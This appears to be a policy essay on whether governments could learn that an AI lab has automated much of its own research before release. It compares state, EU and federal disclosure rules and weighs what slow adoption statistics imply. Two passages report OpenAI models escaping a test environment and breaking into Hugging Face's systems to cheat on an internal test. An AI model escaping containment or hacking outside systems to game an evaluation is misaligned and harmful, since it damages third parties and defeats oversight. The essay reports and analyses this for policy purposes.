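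A release trigger, however, delays the report for as long as the lab keeps the model to itself. If the lab sells only smaller models distilled from a large one, the reports never cover the large one. Few labs would give up months of revenue just to avoid a report, but a lab that already wanted to keep its best model private would not have to report on it.

A law could instead require labs to report when they train a model with more than a set amount of compute. That would reveal a large new model before release, but it would miss a lab that had only given its existing agents more work. To cover that case, the law would have to require reports on fixed dates that include how the lab uses its agents.

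OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that evaluations triggered by deployment may not show governments enough about how capabilities develop over time.

### Does the EU's AI Act reach internal use?

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission says these rules apply to providers that place such models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret it, also ties the duties to the market (EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*).

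Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they give the EU's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the time they place it on the market. They update the reports on their most capable marketed models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They publish summaries of the reports only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

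A provider's duty to notify the European Commission can start before a model is released. The provider must give notice within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 training operations. The Commission then finds out that a large model is coming, but not how much research the model will do for the lab.

Apollo Research argues that the Act also covers internal deployment. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development, but only until the developer places the model on the market or puts it into service. In Apollo Research's view, this exclusion ends when staff start to use the model, because internal use counts as deployment. The Act's definition of "putting into service" supports this, because it includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU.

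The main counterargument, which Apollo Research acknowledges, is that Article 2(1)(a) mentions only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. The Act applies "putting into service" to AI systems, such as a complete coding agent, rather than to the model inside. A lab could therefore accept that its internal coding agent is a system in service but deny that it must report on the model to the AI Office. Duties on systems would add little, because the strictest apply to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and AI research is not listed.

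A lab could also rely on two exemptions. The Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which might cover a model that the lab never intends to sell. The recital would exempt a provider's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could reply that a model that writes the code for the next commercial model is essential to a product. The lab could answer that customers can use the finished product without it. It is also unclear whether use by researchers in San Francisco or London counts as use in the EU.

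If the narrow interpretation is correct, the AI Office would receive no report on an unreleased model that caused the doubling until the lab placed the model on the EU market. If Apollo Research is right, the lab might have to assess the model's risks earlier, but it could still omit the share of research that AI leads from that assessment.

### Voluntary tests by government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements. CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after release. Officials can learn from these tests that an unreleased model exists and how well it performs on research tasks. They do not learn how many of the lab's experiments are run by AI agents, and if a lab does not plan to release a model, there may be no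 pre-release test.

The public may learn even less. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that advocacy groups have asked the White House for more transparency about its voluntary AI safety framework. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. They asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

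The table applies the hypothetical case to each channel.

| Channel | What triggers it | Would it show the doubling? | When | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's internal-use summary | Every three months, or the lab's own schedule | Only if the lab's risk assessment and summary mention it | Spring 2027 or later | A few state officials |
| New York's internal-use summary | Every three months | Only if the lab's risk assessment and summary mention it | Spring 2027 | The new state office |
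| State incident reports | A critical safety incident | No, if nothing goes wrong | Within 72 hours or 15 days of an incident | State officials |
| California's transparency report | Deployment to a third party | Possibly, as part of a risk assessment | The next release | The public, with redactions |
| Illinois's audit | Yearly from 2028 | Probably not directly | 2028 | The public, with redactions |
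| EU model report | Placing on the market, on the narrow interpretation | Possibly, as part of a risk assessment | The next release in the EU | The AI Office |
| US and UK tests | A voluntary agreement | They could show a better model, but not how the lab uses it | Usually shortly before release | The institute's staff |

### Proposals in Congress and the states

The main federal bill, the Great American AI Act, mostly follows the states. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, it would require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents to CAISI's director. CAISI would also license organisations to audit large developers. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but argues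 that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws. If it replaced the California and New York summaries without requiring something similar, governments would learn less about internal use than they will starting in January.

Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The secretary would need some reason to ask, but might not have to wait for a release. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

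In June, Anthropic proposed mandatory independent tests for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, with government power to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). In the hypothetical case, there is no deployment to block unless the law counts internal use as deployment. A Massachusetts proposal would make developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). A fixed schedule like this would suit the hypothetical case better if the evaluators also examined unreleased models and how the lab used them.

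### OpenAI's plan to track self-improvement

OpenAI's blueprint deals most directly with automated AI research. Companies would evaluate their progress towards recursive self-improvement, publish a description of how they track it, and share measurements with CAISI. Independent assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check the measurements and would also look at highly capable models in internal use. CAISI would use the findings to advise policymakers.

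In September, OpenAI said that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also called on governments to develop common measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the labs' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

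If the agreed measurements included the share of research that AI leads, CAISI would see the rise from 26% to 52% in the lab's next submission. The public might see it too, subject to redactions for security and trade secrets. But the blueprint does not say how often labs would have to submit measurements, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI concedes this and wants CAISI to develop measures with developers and others, so the labs would help design the measures that governments use to judge them. The Institute also objects that the blueprint expects the state to do most of the work while treating the leading companies as indispensable partners rather than businesses to regulate.

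OpenAI has changed its position on unreleased models in one respect. Its June blueprint called for reports of critical safety incidents involving deployed models. By September, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, Lehane also wanted labs to notify organisations whose systems a model breaks into during development or evaluation. Notification would help the victims, but it would not show how much research AI does when nothing goes wrong.

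### METR's case for disclosure

In March 2025, METR urged the US government to measure how far the leading American developers had automated their R&D and how much they relied on AI. This is the quantity that doubles in the hypothetical case. METR also suggested that the government prepare to require reports of training runs and deployments above a certain size, in case this became necessary.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR asks for transparency about nonpublic models but accepts that labs need not share everything. Labs should publish their policies on when to scale up, how to disclose dangerous capabilities and how to manage the risks of internal use. Stronger whistleblower protections would help the public trust that labs follow those policies.

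PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a METR proposal for labs to share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do. Labs could give different information to government bodies, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries. For example, a lab might publish the 52% figure, show officials the records behind it, and let a few researchers check how the lab classified the work.

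### Secrecy, burden and expertise

The most serious objection is that reports could help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions to METR's assessment. A bare percentage is less sensitive than a training method, because a competitor that reads "52%" doesn't learn how the lab achieved it. But the figure might still persuade the competitor to move chips from experiments to agents.

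Confidential reporting, which California already uses for its summaries, reduces this risk. But it requires the public to trust officials to notice a problem and act on it. A government file on every leading lab would also attract spies, and each additional agency that receives the reports is another place where they could leak.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that complete openness would make rules for AI alignment far simpler to work out and enforce. Evaluators such as METR now have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. A law could put that burden on the labs instead. California does this for the documents it makes developers publish. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five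 years.

Governments could compromise by collecting each lab's figures confidentially and publishing only aggregates. Suppose AI leads 26%, 30% and 34% of research at three labs, and the first lab's share then rises to 52%. The average goes from 30% to about 39%, so the public sees an increase but not that one lab's share has doubled. An agency could instead publish the highest share without naming the lab. That figure would jump from 34% to 52%, but with only three labs, competitors might guess which one it was. Official statisticians would probably withhold figures that could identify a lab, but Congress could write different confidentiality rules for safety reports.

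Disclosure can also discourage labs from looking for problems. METR acknowledges this risk, according to PulseAugur, and California's law carries it because labs must disclose only the assessments they have made. Requiring labs to report a fixed set of measurements every quarter, whatever the results, would make it harder for them to avoid looking.

Labs may also complain about the cost, but the laws exempt small developers from the heaviest duties, and Lehane wants federal rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced labs. OpenAI and Anthropic already collect and publish similar figures. Labs could more reasonably complain about repeating the work for several governments. California may accept an equivalent federal report in place of its own for critical incidents, but not for summaries of internal use.

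Officials also need to understand what they receive. In California the summaries go to an emergency agency, and in New York they go to a financial regulator. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise and access. But the company's blueprint says that CAISI needs permanent legal status, more money, easier hiring and secure computers before it takes on much more. Outside auditors could do some of the work, although California has until January 2029 to set up its register of AI auditors.

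Even an official with little technical training would notice a rise from 26% to 52%. It takes more expertise to find out whether the lab has changed how it classifies its research, so the law would need to set fixed definitions and let someone inspect the underlying records.

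## Does it matter that adoption statistics miss these gains?

A government that relies on adoption statistics could learn of a gain inside a lab months or years after it happened. That would be soon enough for many purposes, because a model that nobody outside the lab uses does not replace workers elsewhere or cure any patients. But it would be too late if the lab could use the model to build much stronger ones, or if the model could harm people outside the lab before release.

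### The case that it matters little

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's benefits and risks arise only when people deploy it, so they conclude in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development". They apply this even to self-improving AI, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, where a better design can't remove them.

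Medicine is one of Narayanan's examples. Clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Suppose a drug takes 3 years of laboratory research and 12 years of trials. If AI made the research ten times faster, the drug would arrive after 12.3 years instead of 15. A health ministry that heard about the AI a year late would still have more than a decade to prepare.

Office work has similar limits. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, so even instant coding would make the whole job at most 1.5 times faster. Businesses also need AI to be reliable. In tests of models released over about two years, Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan therefore doesn't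 expect any milestone in a lab to suddenly put everyone out of work.

Some economists reach a similar conclusion while accepting that AI is improving very quickly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If one kind of work accounts for 2% of the economy's costs and machines start doing it for free, output rises by only about 2% as long as all other work takes as much effort as before. Conversable Economist (2026) reads Jones's argument as implying that AI will have a modest effect on growth for a decade or two. In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, summarised by Markus' Academy, AI may eventually produce explosive growth, but weak links delay it by 75 years.

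If these economists are right, most of a new model's economic effects will come long after its release, and adoption data will show the early stages. That is a good argument for not worrying if statistics on wages or growth arrive a few months late. The argument is much weaker for AI research, because a lab can avoid most of the obstacles that slow everyone else.

### What can happen before release

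An AI lab can let its own model write and run experiments without finding a buyer or waiting for another organisation to change, whereas a hospital needs trained staff, evidence of safety and often a regulator's permission before AI changes how it treats patients. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that much of AI research is software engineering, which models already do well. He expects some human bottlenecks to remain, such as arguments over which projects get computing power.

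A lab could also use each model to help build the next, so several rounds of improvement might happen before customers saw the results. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Patel thinks automating AI research would then compress so much progress into one year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

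Faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous capability is two years away at a lab's old pace, and a government needs 18 months to get ready for it. At that pace, the government can wait six months and still be ready in time. But if AI triples the lab's pace, the capability arrives after eight months. Adoption statistics would not show the speedup, so a government relying on them might still wait six months and have only two left to prepare.

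In a September 2026 reply to Anthropic's figures on automation, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating the research process, and that neither guarantees faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster. METR has since found that progress at Anthropic did speed up, at least on tasks that are easy to grade. It is still unknown whether this speed-up will lead to further ones.

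The best evidence on Narayanan's side comes from a trial in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected both attempts. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed some impressive ideas but quickly dropped them after testing them on poor data, and left more than half of one budget unspent. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were judging work written by AI. Even agents that need a person to choose the questions could also speed up a lab's research a lot.

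Unreleased models can also directly harm organizations that have not adopted them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a controlled test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal test. Fortune (2026) reported that one was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more powerful unreleased model.

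Adoption statistics don't cover agents run in a test, so they would be no more useful as a warning even if running agents in a test counted as deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that it does, and that the incident therefore fits their rule that risks arise when AI is deployed.

How much worse such incidents could become depends partly on whether AI needs experience of the outside world to become very powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does and expect this to limit the pace of progress. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, disagrees. He argues in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that people might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

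Jones's weak links slow AI's benefits because many parts of the economy have to improve together, but they can also make AI more dangerous because an attacker may need to break only one part. Jones gives the example of someone hacking the financial system with AI that is superhuman at software engineering. That could happen while most businesses still barely use AI.

Both sides of this debate want to know about gains inside labs. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with the other side, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes automated AI research leading to superintelligence. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* says that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should look out for it. Kapoor and colleagues have since founded a research organisation, STABL, which plans to test claims about recursive self-improvement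 to get early warnings. Narayanan thinks a process in which AI improves itself without people is a better target for regulation than computing thresholds, because human control could fail there.

### How much should slow adoption change an estimate?

People who disagree about what is happening inside the labs can still agree on how to update their estimates. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing slow adoption = odds before × (chance of slow adoption with strong research automation / chance of slow adoption without it)

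"Strong research automation" here means that AI does nearly all of the research at some lab. We can borrow starting estimates from a related question, which is whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. Suppose two observers start with probabilities of 20% and 50% that strong research automation will happen by the end of 2027, and then see adoption grow slowly throughout that year.

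Ball expects the automation to happen almost entirely out of public view. If so, the chance of slow adoption might be 88% with the automation and 90% without it. A starting estimate of 20% means odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 0.88/0.90 gives 0.244, or a probability of 19.6%, so a year of data has lowered the estimate by less than half a percentage point.

The result changes if automation of ordinary jobs has to come first. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Erdil co-wrote, argues that AI able to replace researchers entirely could also do most other jobs. Companies would have good reason to use it there, because the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. The public would therefore see large waves of automation before AI fully took over research. Under this theory, the chance of seeing slow adoption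 might be only 30% if strong research automation were happening, compared with 90% if it were not.

| Chance of slow adoption with and without strong automation | Starting estimate | Estimate after slow adoption | Estimate after fast adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% and 90% | 20% | 19.6% | 23% |
| 88% and 90% | 50% | 49% | 55% |
| 30% and 90% | 20% | 8% | 64% |
| 30% and 90% | 50% | 25% | 88% |

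The four probabilities in the first column's two cases are invented, but the arguments behind them can be compared. Epoch AI argues partly that research takes more than reasoning. It judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only 6 of 14 typical tasks of medical scientists, who also have to prepare tissue samples and handle toxic materials. The need for physical work applies less to AI researchers, who do almost all of their work on computers. But they still have to manage long projects and work with colleagues, and an AI that could do both would be useful in many other jobs.

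*AI 2027* supports the first case, because its writers agreed in the joint statement that AI would spread fairly gradually until it could do virtually everything people can. If those who expect an intelligence explosion and those who doubt it both predict slow adoption for the next few years, slow adoption can't do much to settle their disagreement.

The answer also depends on whether the automation is partial or full. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled came in a year when the share of US employers using AI rose only gradually, so partial automation doesn't need a surge in adoption. Full automation might need one, and someone who accepts Epoch AI's argument should treat slow adoption as evidence against full automation.

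Repeated adoption figures add little evidence about these gains. The Census Bureau publishes about 26 adoption rates a year. If they were independent and each multiplied the odds of these gains by 0.88/0.90, a year of them would reduce an estimate of 50% to 36%. But they are not independent, because firms that were slow to adopt AI in March are mostly still slow in April for the same reasons. After the first few, the rest are easy to predict whatever is happening in the labs.

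Slow adoption does not refute fast progress inside a lab. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel replies to a reader who uses AI at work every day and objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel agrees that current models can't automate all office work and says that their poor ability to learn makes them less productive. Both may be right, because the reader is describing office work and Patel is describing progress inside labs.

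The lack of a signal in the statistics is also not evidence that a lab is hiding a gain. Ball thinks most of the public might not notice even a dramatic acceleration, but they would also notice nothing if there were no acceleration. In all four rows of the table, slow adoption makes strong automation slightly or much less likely. Anyone who believes in a hidden gain needs other evidence, such as a lab's records or an outside assessment.

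### What adoption data are good for

Adoption data are much more useful for questions about the people and firms that use AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that forecasts of job losses differ because they depend on many uncertain factors, including how fast AI spreads, how well firms and workers adapt, and what models cost. Surveys and payment records can help estimate all three, though they can't show how fast capabilities are improving inside the labs.

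Judging AI's effect on jobs requires comparing adoption with employment. Narayanan notes that radiologists have taken up AI enthusiastically and that their numbers have grown, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that the profession would almost disappear within five years. One reason for the growth is that people want more of a service when it becomes faster and cheaper. With only one of the two figures, a reader might have concluded that radiologists were losing their jobs or that they weren't using AI.

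It also helps to know what people use AI for. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but some used it for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A hospital regulator would learn more from the 12% than from the overall adoption rate.

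Payment records can show whether AI is getting cheaper for businesses, and surveys can show whether small firms or poorer regions are falling behind. A subsidy might help if small firms rarely use AI because it costs too much, but training would be a better use of the money if they can afford AI and don't know what to do with it. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Alex Imas, recommends training and instructions from management as ways to turn faster individual tasks into gains for a whole company. Repeated surveys could test whether firms that try this get more out of AI.

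Finance ministries need to know when AI might start to reduce wage tax revenue. Import AI quotes Korinek and McKelvey's warning that a ministry using conventional data for ten-year projections will underestimate this risk. One reader replied that GDP is a trailing indicator and was never meant to give advance warning. Adoption data can give a little more notice. If firms in an industry say they are handing whole jobs to AI, the ministry can check how much tax those jobs bring in without waiting for payroll figures to fall.
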